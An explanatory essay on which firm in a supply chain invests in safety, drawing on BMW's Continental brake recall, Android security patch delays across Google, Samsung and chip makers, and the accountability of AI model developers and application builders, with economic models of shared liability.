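# Who pays for safety when one firm builds the core and another builds the product: cars, Android phones and AI applications

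## How a product is split, and what counts as investing in safety

Many products come from a chain of firms. One firm makes the core logic, the hardware or software that decides how the product behaves, and another builds it into something people buy. Carmakers buy complete braking and driver-assistance systems. Phone makers build handsets around Google's Android operating system. Many businesses now sell chatbots that run on AI models from a few large developers. The question of which firm spends money and time on preventing a failure, and why, comes before the usual question of who is to blame for it.

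A firm's layer is its position in the supply chain. The core vendor supplies the core logic. In cars, the core vendor is a first-tier supplier, a company that sells whole systems directly to carmakers. For Android phones it is Google, and for AI applications it is the developer of a foundation model, a large AI model that others adapt to particular uses. The integrator, which is the carmaker, handset maker or AI application builder, builds the core into a finished product.

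### Three products

The brakes in recent BMWs came from Continental, a German first-tier supplier whose automotive arm is now a separate company, AUMOVIO. AUMOVIO (2026) describes the current version of the system as one compact unit that combines the master cylinder, the brake booster and functions such as anti-lock braking and stability control. BMW fits the unit to its cars and sells them under its own name. BMW can also connect to the cars after the sale. Just Auto reported that BMW could check about 1.2 million delivered cars for a brake fault through wireless software updates. But dealers had to replace faulty units, which BMW does not make.

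A Samsung phone is split differently. Google writes Android and publishes most of its source code. Samsung adds its own interface and apps, adapts the system to the phone's chips, and sells the handset. Google can update some components directly, but a fix deep in the operating system usually reaches the owner only after Samsung builds and tests its own version, and sometimes a mobile network must approve it first. The patch gap is the delay between when a fix exists in one layer and when it reaches the device.

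A travel agency that wants a chatbot can buy access to a foundation model over the internet. The agency writes the instructions, connects the model to its booking data and puts its own name on the chat window. It can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon, but only the model developer can retrain the model. Retraining may change the behaviour of every product that uses the model, including products the developer doesn't know about.

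The European Union's AI Act has its own names for these firms. Under Article 3(3) (reproduced online by Ariadne), a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. The model developer can therefore be the provider of a model, and the travel agency the provider of a system. The law firm Matheson (2026) points out that the Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to go into many downstream systems. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The agency may well be a deployer too, since one organisation can hold several roles at once under the guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

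Academic writers often call the firm in the middle the "deployer". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) do so deliberately in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, and call the Act's deployer the "user". "Application builder" is a safer name for the middle firm.

These labels carry duties, though the duties for chatbots are fairly light. Traveltalk, a trade publication, advises agencies to tell customers from the start that they are dealing with AI, and PhocusWire puts the possible fine for breaking the transparency rules at up to 3% of global turnover. A chatbot can follow these rules and still quote the wrong cancellation terms.

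### Effort, testing and incident ownership

"Investing in safety" covers at least three things that people often confuse. Safety effort is the money, staff and time used to make harm less likely or less severe. Testing responsibility is the duty, under law, contract or custom, to check a part or the whole product before and after release. Incident ownership is the job of investigating, fixing, reporting and paying when the product causes harm.

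They can fall on three different organisations. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The diagnostics firm that makes the tool buys a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments, and a hospital uses the tool on patients. Suppose the voice model sometimes drops the word "no" from a dictated sentence. The lasting fix is to train the voice model better, and only its maker can do that work. The diagnostics firm has to satisfy the medical devices regulator that the whole tool is safe. The patient who gets the wrong report complains to the hospital, which must then find out what happened and perhaps pay compensation for an error in a model it did not choose.

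Each party also knows different things. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know how their models can fail but not how they will eventually be used, while users know the use but may never hear about the failure modes. The firms in between customise the models, often with less technical skill than the developer. Brown adds that a small company selling directly to customers may lack the access or power to deal with every risk passed down from firms further up the chain.

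Incident ownership can itself be split between firms, as it was with BMW's brakes. According to BMW's *Integrated Brake (IB) Chronology* (2024), the company's monitoring of cars on the road detected a rising trend in possible faults in October 2023, and BMW contacted the supplier. In November the supplier reported that something might have gone wrong in production. BMW decided on a US recall in February 2024. In June it noticed warranty claims from cars outside the recall, and in August it widened the recall to include vehicles it had previously thought were unaffected. BMW knew of no accidents or injuries. S&P Global (2024) reported that the root cause was poor cleanliness at a Continental plant in Hungary, which had affected circuit boards.

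So the missing effort was the supplier's, while BMW detected the problem, reported it to the regulator (US law puts that duty on carmakers) and dealt with customers. In September 2024 BMW announced extra warranty costs in the high three-digit millions of euros, with more than 1.5 million vehicles affected worldwide. Fortune (2024) reported that Continental had set aside a sum in the middle double-digit millions. Almost two years later AUMOVIO agreed to pay BMW €350 million to end the legal proceedings.

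### Two firms, one expected loss

Why would a supplier spend too little on clean circuit boards, or an integrator too little on checking them? The standard economic account comes from the study of accidents in which two parties can each take care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, writes the total cost to society as

x + y + p(x, y)h

where x and y are the two parties' spending on care, p is the probability of an accident, which falls as either spends more, and h is the harm. The total is lowest when the last euro each party spends saves exactly one euro of expected harm.

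But a firm minimises its own costs. If it bears a fixed fraction f of the harm, it minimises x + f·p(x, y)h, so it stops spending on safety when the last euro reduces its own share of the harm by one euro. A firm that bears half the harm therefore stops while one more euro would still prevent two euros of harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) analyse this case, which they call "strict division of losses", and conclude that both parties take too little care.

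In an invented example, a fault would cause a loss of €100 million and has a 20% chance of happening if neither firm takes precautions, so the expected loss is €20 million. The core vendor can run checks that cost €4 million and cut the expected loss by €7 million. The integrator can run different checks that cost €3 million and cut it by €5 million. Each set of checks saves more than it costs. Together they cost €7 million and leave an expected loss of €8 million, a total of €15 million. The table shows, in millions of euros, what happens when each firm considers only its own costs.

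| Who bears the loss | Core vendor | Integrator | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core vendor bears all | Spends 4 to save 7 | Spends nothing | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Integrator bears all | Spends nothing | Spends 3 to save 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Half each | Spends nothing: 4 would save it 3.5 | Spends nothing: 3 would save it 2.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The even split gives the worst result, partly because the example lets each firm spend only all or nothing. If the firms could spend by degrees, each would probably spend something, though still too little. No fixed split reaches €15 million, because the vendor runs its checks only if it bears at least 57% of the loss and the integrator only if it bears at least 60%, and those shares add up to more than 100%.

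A rule that depends on conduct can do better. Suppose the vendor bears the whole loss if it skipped its checks, and the integrator bears it otherwise. The vendor spends €4 million on checks to avoid an expected bill of at least €15 million. The integrator then bears the loss, so it spends €3 million on its own checks to cut the expected loss from €13 million to €8 million. This is how Shavell explains the negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a standard the court sets. The rule is hard to apply because the court has to know what each party did and what it should have done, and the right level of care for one generally depends on the other's costs. The standard also leaves out any care the court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror, and how thoroughly an AI company tests its own model before release may be a similar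 case.

Unlike the strangers in the basic model, a core vendor and an integrator have a contract, so they can agree in advance who runs which checks and who pays, which ought to help. But a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent that harm. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the integrator in the example bears all the liability but owns only €50 million. Its checks now save it €2.5 million and still cost €3 million, so it skips them. A start-up selling a product built on someone else's model could easily be in that position.

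### The cheapest preventer

A simpler rule is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger credit the idea to a 1970 work by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He had in mind accidents that either party alone could prevent. If the parties could bargain freely beforehand, the one with the lower cost would take the precaution. Where bargaining is too expensive, a court can get the same result by making that party bear the loss. In Shavell's example, one party can prevent a loss of 100 for 10 and the other can prevent it for 20. Only the first should act, since it would be wasteful for both to do so.

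Shavell also warns that the idea misleads when both parties should act, which he considers the usual case. In the invented example, putting everything on the core vendor gives a total of €17 million when €15 million was possible. The idea also runs into trouble when the parties cannot see each other's costs. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, shows that they then cannot predict which of them a court will pick as the cheapest preventer, and both invest too little.

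In a layered product, which firm can prevent a fault most cheaply also depends on the fault. Keeping a circuit-board line clean must cost the brake supplier far less than it would cost BMW to open and inspect every unit. If a brake works on the bench but misbehaves in one model of car, the carmaker is more likely to be the right firm to catch it. For AI, NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report, found good reasons to hold both developers and deployers accountable, using "deployers" to include firms that build on models as well as those that run them. Developers know things about the model that others don't, but a system's effects also depend on the setting in which it runs, and some risks appear only there.

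### How anyone can tell who invests

Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. Even an honest figure would depend on what the accountants counted, since an engineer who reviews brake software is doing product development and safety work at the same time. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly company disclosures, recalls, update and repair records, and contracts. The BMW case produced some evidence of each kind, all of which needs interpretation.

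Companies disclose selectively, and they tend to report the cost of failure rather than the cost of prevention. In September 2024 the two firms' published figures for the same brake fault differed at least tenfold, because each firm was estimating its own exposure.

Recalls are public and detailed, but they are listed under the firm that files them, which may not have made the defective part. BMW's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the form that carmakers send to the US road-safety regulator, lists Continental as the component's manufacturer and gives the cause as "NR" (not reported). A count of recalls by filer would attribute this one to BMW. Counting recalled vehicles also overstates how many are defective, since BMW expected about 1% of the 266,716 vehicles in this recall to have the defect. And a firm that monitors its products closely will find more faults, so a long recall record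 can be a sign of effort on safety.

Update and repair records are attractive because they have exact dates. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V104* (2026) lists 107,113 repaired vehicles in the first quarter of 2025 and 243,841 a year later, or 91% of the total. The dates of phone security updates can be used in the same way. Such records measure how fast known faults are fixed, but they don't cover faults that nobody has looked for or show which firm paid.

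Firms usually publish only their standard contract terms and keep negotiated ones private, so outsiders often cannot use contracts to find out who pays. Even a published sum can be hard to interpret. AUMOVIO announced its €350 million payment together with new BMW business worth more than €1 billion, and an outsider cannot tell whether BMW will return some of the money through the prices it pays for those future parts.

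Three answers to the question of who does the safety work are worth testing. The first is that the integrator does it, because its name is on the product and customers and regulators go to it first. The second is that the core vendor does it, because only the vendor can change the core, and one improvement there protects every product built on it. The third is that much of the work is left undone, because each firm checks its own part and counts on the other for the rest.

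## The view that the integrator ends up investing: carmakers and their suppliers

The case for the integrator is easiest to make in the car industry. A driver whose BMW has faulty brakes goes to a BMW dealer, and has probably never heard of the firm that made them. Only the carmaker sees how the brakes, steering, tyres and software behave together. In most developed countries, the carmaker is also legally responsible for the whole car, including the parts it buys. It can let suppliers do most of the building, but it would be reckless to lose the ability to judge their parts, so it should keep paying for engineers and tests.

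In the invented example of two firms facing one expected loss, the core vendor had no reason to run its checks when the integrator bore the whole loss. The example left out the ways carmakers can influence their suppliers. Carmakers write the specification, choose who gets the next contract, and can often recover some recall costs from the supplier at fault. If these methods work, a carmaker does safety work itself and also makes its suppliers do theirs.

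In the late 1990s several carmakers tried to give up part of this role, but most changed their minds within a few years.

### The attempt to build cars like computers

Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae followed the attempt from 1997 to 2007 in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*. (In the car industry, an OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is a carmaker.) Researchers from the International Motor Vehicle Program, an academic network, interviewed executives, managers and engineers at carmakers and suppliers in seven countries, mostly between 1998 and 2003. The nine carmakers were GM, Ford, Chrysler, Fiat, Renault, Volvo, Hyundai, Nissan and Toyota. Jacobides and colleagues added 22 interviews with executives, analysts, historians and others in 2012 and 2013. The early interviews are more valuable because people were describing plans whose outcome they didn't yet know.

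The model was the personal computer, whose maker could buy a processor from one specialist and a disk drive from another and fit them together because the connections followed common standards. Western carmakers found this attractive partly because they had been slow to catch up with Toyota by copying its methods. Toyota's plants used less labour and produced fewer defects. Investors also disliked how much capital carmakers tied up in factories for a poor return.

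In the 1980s, Fiat started building large sections of the car, soon called modules, in-house on separate lines, so it could test each one for defects before it went into the vehicle. In the 1990s it began passing this work to suppliers with cheaper labour. Ford wanted simpler assembly plants, so it had suppliers deliver complete seats, instrument panels and front ends from nearby sites. At this stage, the change was mostly in who assembled the parts.

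The ambition then grew to having suppliers design the modules as well as build them, while carmakers concentrated on whatever they did best. Ford's chief executive announced that Ford would become a "consumer services company". GM spun off its parts business as Delphi in 1999, and Ford spun off Visteon a year later. Suppliers merged so they could bid for whole modules, and the number with more than $10 billion in revenue rose from four in 1997 to ten in 2004. Chrysler may have had less choice than the others. A Ford interviewee said Chrysler had to rely on suppliers because it had lost its own engineers.

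Carmakers could have seen a danger in the comparison with computers, since computer makers had lost power and profit to suppliers such as Intel. The comparison was also wrong. Carliss Baldwin, an academic whose book on modularity was required reading for engineers at one American carmaker, recalled that she and her co-author had worried more about power passing to suppliers than about whether their framework fitted cars.

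Car modules mostly didn't work like computer components. A disk drive does one job and connects in a standard way, so its maker can improve it without consulting anyone. A car "module" was a bundle of parts that sat near each other on the assembly line. Each carmaker had its own designs, and how the bundle behaved depended on parts outside it. A supplier therefore could not redesign a module alone, and the carmaker still had to think about what was inside.

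Several departments inside the carmakers saw this early. Purchasing managers feared that a powerful supplier could renegotiate the terms once the carmaker depended on it. Manufacturing managers doubted that suppliers would build modules more efficiently than the carmakers' own plants did. Product engineers doubted that suppliers could design modules well, and often repeated the supplier's design work themselves, which Jacobides and colleagues call "shadow engineering".

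Shadow engineering is probably the most direct evidence in the study for the integrator view. The carmaker paid a supplier to do the design and then paid its own engineers to go over it. It needed people who could have done the work themselves to tell whether the supplier's design was good enough, even though the second payment is waste by the logic of the cheapest preventer.

Suppliers, in turn, complained that carmakers wouldn't listen to their ideas, refused to accept parts standardised across several customers, and paid too little for suppliers to build up the skills that carmakers accused them of lacking. Suppliers also came to see that taking over certification, the formal assurance that a car meets safety standards, would be undesirable and perhaps impossible. So when carmakers took control back, suppliers protested about losing design work but no longer wanted the legal duties that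 came with it.

Fiat dropped its modular strategy by 2001, and by 2005 it was bringing the design of core products back to its central engineering group. Ford quietly disbanded its Modularity Task Force in 2003. Chrysler kept some supplier-built modules but stopped designing them jointly. Hyundai went furthest with modules, but its main supplier, Mobis, had grown out of Hyundai's own parts divisions, and the two worked almost as one company. Toyota had never joined the move to modules. In 1999 one of its executives predicted that competitors would have quality problems with them, and Toyota explored the idea internally first.

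Carmakers still bought most of their parts, but they kept or took back the job of deciding how the parts should work together. Seats are a late example. In 2005 carmakers bought about 70% of their seats as complete units from one supplier and had the other 30% assembled from separately bought components. By 2015 the proportions had reversed, and Johnson Controls, the largest seat maker, wanted to leave the business.

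The study is about control and profit, and it did not measure spending on safety. Carmakers had a strong commercial reason to take back design, since they wanted to go on keeping at least 70% of the industry's value, as they had between 1984 and 2004. Jacobides and colleagues describe complaints about suppliers' skills as partly a "pretext" for keeping control. The researchers also chose companies that were trying modules and outsourcing on a large scale, and did not include Volkswagen, one of the biggest carmakers.

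These limits are real, but they matter less than they might, because a carmaker that keeps its engineers to protect its profits still has engineers who can find a bad design. The study cannot show how many of them it would keep if profit were the only reason. Legal duties are the other reason, and the study lists them among the things that pulled carmakers back.

### Certification and the duty to recall

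Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a defect in equipment that was on the car when its first buyer received it counts as a defect in the car, and the carmaker counts as the manufacturer of that equipment. In a recall, BMW is therefore treated as the manufacturer of the brakes that Continental supplied.

The manufacturer's duties start before the sale. It must certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and under the U.S. Code it may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. American carmakers certify their own cars, so there is no government inspector to share the blame. A company that fitted brakes without validating them (checking that they perform as specified in its own vehicle) would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care. Industry practice goes well beyond the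 statute. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, sets out how the carmaker and its supplier divide the work.

Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker that learns of a defect in vehicles it has sold, and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety, must notify the regulator, owners and dealers. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires the carmaker to report to the regulator within five working days of that decision. The report must identify the affected vehicles, explain how they differ from similar ones outside the recall, estimate what share has the defect, and name the company that made the faulty component.

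The carmaker then has to fix the problem free of charge. The U.S. Code lets it choose between repairing the car, replacing it and refunding the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or give a refund. Sixty days without an adequate repair is normally enough to show that the time was unreasonable. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the car's first sale.

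A supplier's duty to report a defect depends on how many carmakers used the part. If only one did, a report by either firm satisfies the rule for both. If several did, the supplier must report on the part and each carmaker on its own vehicles. The supplier must also name every manufacturer that bought the part, which matters when one component is in many brands of car, as Takata's airbags were. The duty to fix the defect, however, falls on the carmakers. In an older letter about a defective fan, NHTSA explained that the vehicle makers would have to recall and remedy it because they are responsible for original equipment. *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still placed this duty on carmakers in 2025.

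Two kinds of supplier are exceptions. Tyre makers must remedy their own defective tyres, including those that came with a new car, and makers of replacement parts are responsible for those parts. For example, the carmaker is responsible for a failed brake pad that came with the car, but the pad's maker is responsible if the owner bought it later in a shop. In both exceptions the supplier sells under its own name or directly to the public, so the duty tends to fall on the firm that the customer can identify.

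Some vehicles pass through two or more manufacturers, such as an ambulance built on another company's chassis. For each safety standard, the U.S. Code lets the later manufacturer either certify that it followed the instructions that came with the incomplete vehicle or take responsibility for compliance itself. An integrator can therefore rely on the core vendor's work to some extent if it stays within the vendor's documented limits, but it is responsible for compliance if it goes beyond them.

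These duties give a carmaker a practical reason to keep its engineers. It has to decide whether a fault is dangerous, work out which cars have it and design a repair, and it can't do that well if only the supplier understands the part. BMW did find the brake fault, as the argument predicts, but only in cars that people were already driving, because neither certification nor its own validation had caught it. The law gave BMW good reason to look for faults and deal with them, but preventing this one still depended mostly on the supplier.

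### Evidence from defects

If the carmaker's involvement makes cars safer, defects should be rarer where it knows its parts and suppliers well. Three quantitative studies are relevant, but none compares carmakers that kept their design skills with those that lost them.

*Does component sharing help or hurt reliability?* (Ramdas and Randall, 2008) uses car-industry data to study parts that a firm puts into several of its products. It measures reliability as the average time before a part fails. Parts lasted longer when the industry had more experience with them, which favours sharing. But they also lasted longer when engineers had designed them for one particular product, so a shared part may lose some reliability from a poorer fit.

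The second result supports the integrator view, because the carmaker is best placed to judge fit. The first result counts against that view when a supplier sells the same part to many carmakers, because the supplier may see far more failures than any one customer and so learn faster.

The distance between a supplier and the assembly plant seems to matter too. Kellogg Insight's *Having a Far-Flung Supply Chain May Lead to More Product Defects* describes a study of more than 600 car models by Bray, Serpa and Colak. Consumers were more likely to report a defect in a component the farther it had travelled to the plant. In their academic paper, they estimate that a tenfold increase in distance raises a component's expected defect rate by 3.9%. If ten parts in every thousand were defective with a supplier 100 kilometres away, about 10.4 would be defective with one 1,000 kilometres away.

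The effect is small, and the study's explanation is that firms find it harder to collaborate over long distances. An engineer who can drive to the supplier's factory in an hour will probably go more often. This fits the idea that joint work between the two firms prevents defects, but we can't tell from it whose effort falls as the distance grows. The defects consumers report also include many that have nothing to do with safety.

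A supplier's distance can also reflect other factors. A distant supplier is often foreign, and a carmaker that buys abroad may also be reducing its number of suppliers. *Global sourcing and quality recalls* (2014), which looks at several industries, treats outsourcing, foreign suppliers, relocated production and supplier numbers as separate influences on recalls. This is sensible because a carmaker can outsource to a firm next door and keep checking its work, so outsourcing alone is a poor explanation for recalls.

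### When the supplier's software drives the car

Automated-driving software decides what the car should do, while a brake only does what the driver asks, so a carmaker that buys the software is buying something much closer to the core of the product. Within the car industry, this is where the integrator view seems most likely to fail.

MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024), in *Revisiting Disruption*, expect carmakers to keep their position. They find that the division of work between firms has changed little in the move to electric cars, although many analysts had predicted that battery makers and new entrants would take over the industry. They are more cautious about automated driving, because software is easier to separate from the rest of the product, changes quickly and reaches cars through updates, and large technology companies already have a bigger role there. But a car is still a heavy,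 fast and dangerous object in a public place, so carmakers rarely adopt the newest technology before validating it thoroughly, and regulation and liability protect their position.

The evidence for this comes from interviews, industry events, news coverage and other academic work. The interviewees were overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe, with few if any from China. That is a serious gap, because some Chinese carmakers have handed over more to suppliers than their Western competitors have.

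Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells to carmakers in three ways. It supplies individual parts, or a complete driving system for cars that carry the carmaker's brand. In its closest partnerships, it also helps define and design the car and sells it in Huawei shops. The best-known of these partners is Seres, which builds the Aito cars. Huawei has always insisted that it does not make cars.

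In 2021 Chen Hong, then chairman of SAIC, one of China's largest carmakers, explained why SAIC would not buy a complete driving system from a company like Huawei. He said Huawei would become the soul and SAIC only the body, and SAIC wanted to keep its soul in its own hands. The remark became famous in the Chinese industry and sums up the integrator view. In 2025 SAIC and Huawei launched a joint brand, Shangjie, under Huawei's closest model of cooperation. SAIC kept its other brands, and so some of its independence, but it had objected on principle and changed its mind when Huawei's technology helped to sell cars.

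Western carmakers face a milder version of the same choice. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, long sold its driver-assistance chips and software as a closed package. The carmaker could test how the package behaved but not change how it recognised a pedestrian. Mobileye later offered tools that let carmakers shape the driving style. Nvidia sells the computer, and a carmaker can write its own driving software or use Nvidia's, as Mercedes-Benz has done for driver assistance in the CLA. In each arrangement, the carmaker still chooses the sensors, connects the software to the brakes and steering, and decides when the car goes on sale.

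### Who promises to pay

Most of these systems are driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving. Even if the supplier's software was steering, the first question after a crash is usually what the driver was doing. Carmakers' promises to pay matter only for systems that allow the driver to stop watching the road.

Volvo made the best-known promise in 2015, when its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo had no such car on sale at the time. Mercedes-Benz has gone further, with a system it actually sold. Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022, could take over in slow motorway traffic while the driver did something else, and the company said it would answer for crashes the system caused. Drive Pilot's laser scanner came from Valeo, a French supplier, but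 a customer would not have to deal with Valeo. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses when its cars in China parked themselves, so that owners would not have to claim on their insurance.

A promise like this gives the carmaker a direct reason to test, because every crash it prevents saves it money. It is also a sign of how confident the company is. But the promises apply to slow motorway traffic and parking, where a car has time to stop and a mistake seldom kills anyone. These carmakers have accepted the risks they can measure, and their promises are much weaker evidence about driving at full speed in a city.

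Recent rules mostly point in the same direction. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to test driver-assistance systems fully and stop exaggerating what they could do. In December 2025 it approved the first cars that let the driver hand over control in limited conditions, which were models from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox. In both cases the ministry dealt with the firm that builds the car, regardless of who had written the software.

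Britain has left it more open which firm takes responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle must have an authorised entity that answers for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The entity can be the carmaker or the software developer. The government planned to bring the system fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of which firms volunteer for the role.

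Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. State law treats a firm that installs automated technology in another company's car as the manufacturer of that technology. Waymo, Google's sister company, meets this definition because it installed its driving system in Jaguar cars and ran them as taxis. Waymo had already taken on the recall duty. In February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 vehicles after two of them hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed in Phoenix.

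Waymo is a software company, but it is the integrator and Jaguar is its supplier. Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, finishes them, puts its own name on them and operates them, rather than selling its software to Jaguar. Responsibility has therefore stayed with the firm that puts the finished product on the road and has not moved to the supplier.

Ordinary car sales are the harder case because control over the driving software has moved to the supplier in some partnerships, most clearly in Huawei's, while the carmaker is still largely responsible for certifying and recalling the car. The carmakers of the 1990s could reverse course because they still had engineers who understood seats and instrument panels, and because a new model took four to six years to develop. A carmaker that has never written driving software lacks that expertise, and its supplier may update the system several times a year.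 Seres can test an Aito on the road and refuse to sell it, but if the software makes a dangerous mistake, Seres must ask Huawei to correct it.

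## The view that the core vendor ends up investing: Google, Android and the model developers

The opposite view also starts from Seres's dependence on Huawei. If only the supplier can correct the core, it has to do the work, and it can then give all its customers the same correction at little extra cost.

Suppose n firms build on the same core, and a flaw in it would cost c to find and fix. If each firm expects to lose b from the flaw, the fix is worth making for the group when nb is greater than c, but one firm would pay for it alone only if b is greater than c. For example, if 40 handset makers each expect to lose €300,000 from a flaw that costs €2 million to fix, the fix would save them €12 million in total, but none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

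A core vendor that bears a fraction f of the combined loss will pay for the fix if f × nb is greater than c. Here it needs to bear only a sixth of the loss. In the earlier example, with one vendor and one integrator, the vendor ran its checks only if it bore at least 57%. So a vendor with many customers may have enough reason to act even when most of the loss falls on others.

Google also knows Android's code better than any handset maker, and it can change how its engineers write that code. Many of the worst flaws in phone software are mistakes in how a program handles memory, which an attacker can use to take over the device. Google began writing new parts of Android in languages that prevent most of these mistakes, such as Rust. It reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in about six years. A handset maker could hardly have done this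 alone, since it would have had to rewrite the same code for each new version of Android.

When the core vendor stops updating a device, other developers may be unable to replace its work. GrapheneOS is an independent project that makes a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. After Google ended updates for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 6 Pro in 2026, GrapheneOS kept patching what it could, but it couldn't replace Google's updates to the firmware and drivers (the software that runs the phone's hardware). It therefore stopped advancing the phones' official security date and advised owners to replace the phones, according to Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's own announcements.

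### From a bug report to a phone

Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer by switching to ‘risk-based’ security* (2025) describes how a fix begins. A researcher who finds a security flaw in Android reports it privately to Google. Google's security team checks that the flaw is real, rates its severity and gives it an identifying number. Engineers then write and test a patch, often with the researcher's help.

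At this point Google has a fix that it can't send to most phones. It holds the patch back and releases it with others in the Android Security Bulletin, because publishing the corrected code immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers while handset makers were still preparing their updates. For ten years from August 2015, Google published a bulletin every month and gave handset makers and chip companies a private copy about 30 days earlier. A patch that was ready just after the private copy went out had to wait for the next month's copy.

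The handset maker merges the patches into its own version of Android, adds fixes for its own software and tests the result. It also sets the phone's patch level, a date that shows the owner which bulletin the phone is up to date with. Each bulletin has two dates, according to *50 Shades of Support*, a study presented in 2024 by Acar, Tuncay and colleagues. The earlier date covers Android's own components. The later one also covers the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, and the parts that come from chip companies. Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the earlier date and Google the later one, so two phones showing the same month may not have the same protection.

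If the phone carries a mobile network's brand, the network usually has to approve the update too. Then the owner has to install it.

Google is the core vendor for Samsung, but both depend on chip companies for some fixes, because those companies supply code that Google didn't write and often can't change. A handset maker without the source code for such a component must wait for the chip company to fix it, as XDA Developers explained in 2019. CyberScoop's breakdown of the December 2025 bulletin adds up to 107 fixes. Of these, 51 were in Android's framework and system code, nine were in the kernel, and 47 were in components from Arm, Imagination, MediaTek, Unisoc and Qualcomm.

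### Updating Android without the handset maker

Google responded by moving the boundary between the layers. Android 8, released in 2017, separated the core system more cleanly from the code that makers write for particular hardware, so that makers could adopt new versions with less rework. Android 10, released in 2019, introduced Project Mainline, which packages parts of the system as modules with fixed connections to the rest of it. Google can replace these modules through Google Play, much as it updates an app, without Samsung having to build anything or a mobile network having to approve the change.

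Google chose some of the early modules because they had a poor security record. It said in 2019 that media components, which process the audio and video files people receive, had accounted for nearly 40% of recently patched vulnerabilities. Acar and colleagues counted 25 modular components a few years later.

The carmakers' modules of the 1990s lacked these fixed connections, which is largely why suppliers could not redesign them alone. Google can rewrite a Mainline module without asking how Samsung's camera app works, but handset makers can no longer change that part of the system. Google also does more of the testing, because a faulty module could cause trouble on many brands of phone, including hardware Google has never sold.

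Mainline is the best evidence from the phone industry for the core-vendor view, since Google took over patching that handset makers were doing slowly and now does it for all of them. But it covers only flaws inside the Mainline modules. The kernel and chip-company fixes in the December 2025 bulletin, just over half of the total, still had to go through the handset maker.

The evidence that the new boundaries sped up ordinary updates is weaker. The Samsung phones that received the most updates all launched with Android 9 or 10, and Acar and colleagues credit this to the separation that began with Android 8. But those phones were also expensive models, such as the Galaxy S20, which Samsung had other reasons to keep updated.

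### How long fixes wait

One objection is that a fix protects nobody until it reaches a phone. Acar and colleagues collected about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google devices. They measured the delay between a patch level's date and the day the maker had an update ready.

Samsung's average delay was 25 days while a device was on monthly support, 42 days on quarterly support and 62 days on twice-yearly support. (The paper's introduction has 24, 41 and 63.) A Samsung phone typically moves from monthly to quarterly to twice-yearly support as it ages. The average delay was 32 days for Xiaomi and 35 for Oppo, while Pixel phones had none. Makers normally saw the patches about 30 days before the public did, so even with a 25-day delay, Samsung had many of the fixes for nearly two months before its update was ready.

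Workload is part of the explanation. Samsung had about 1,400 models in 97 countries, tied to 109 mobile networks, and had to prepare and test roughly 20,000 variants of each security update. The study covers only 20 Google devices, so Pixel's record is a poor guide to what Samsung could achieve.

But workload doesn't explain everything. Among Samsung phones on monthly support, those in the five best-served countries waited about 20 days and received around 38 updates over three years. Those in the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, waited about 50 days and received 15 to 17. The mix of models in each country may account for some of the difference. Mobile networks probably don't explain much of it, because phones with a network's brand waited 29 days on average, compared with 26 for other phones.

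In one particularly bad case, Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 5G for monthly updates, but four American versions had gone almost ten months without one. Acar and colleagues matched those versions to 142 known vulnerabilities for which Android's code already contained patches. Six were critical, and an attacker could exploit them remotely without the owner doing anything.

Known vulnerabilities increase quickly after a device loses support. The study estimates that the average device has 382 of them after two years without support, 50 of them critical. These figures come from matching published flaws to each device's Android version and chip, so they measure exposure, not successful attacks. Almost 97% of the update records are Samsung's, so the study is much more informative about Samsung than about other makers. One of its authors, Tuncay, works at Google, but the data come mostly from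 the makers' own announcements and anyone can download them.

In a larger, later study, *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026) analysed 567,000 records from 2014 to 2024, covering 904 devices from six makers. They again found that the timing of updates differed markedly between makers, regions and types of device. About 90% of the vulnerabilities on unpatched devices could be exploited without any action by the user and with little sophistication from the attacker.

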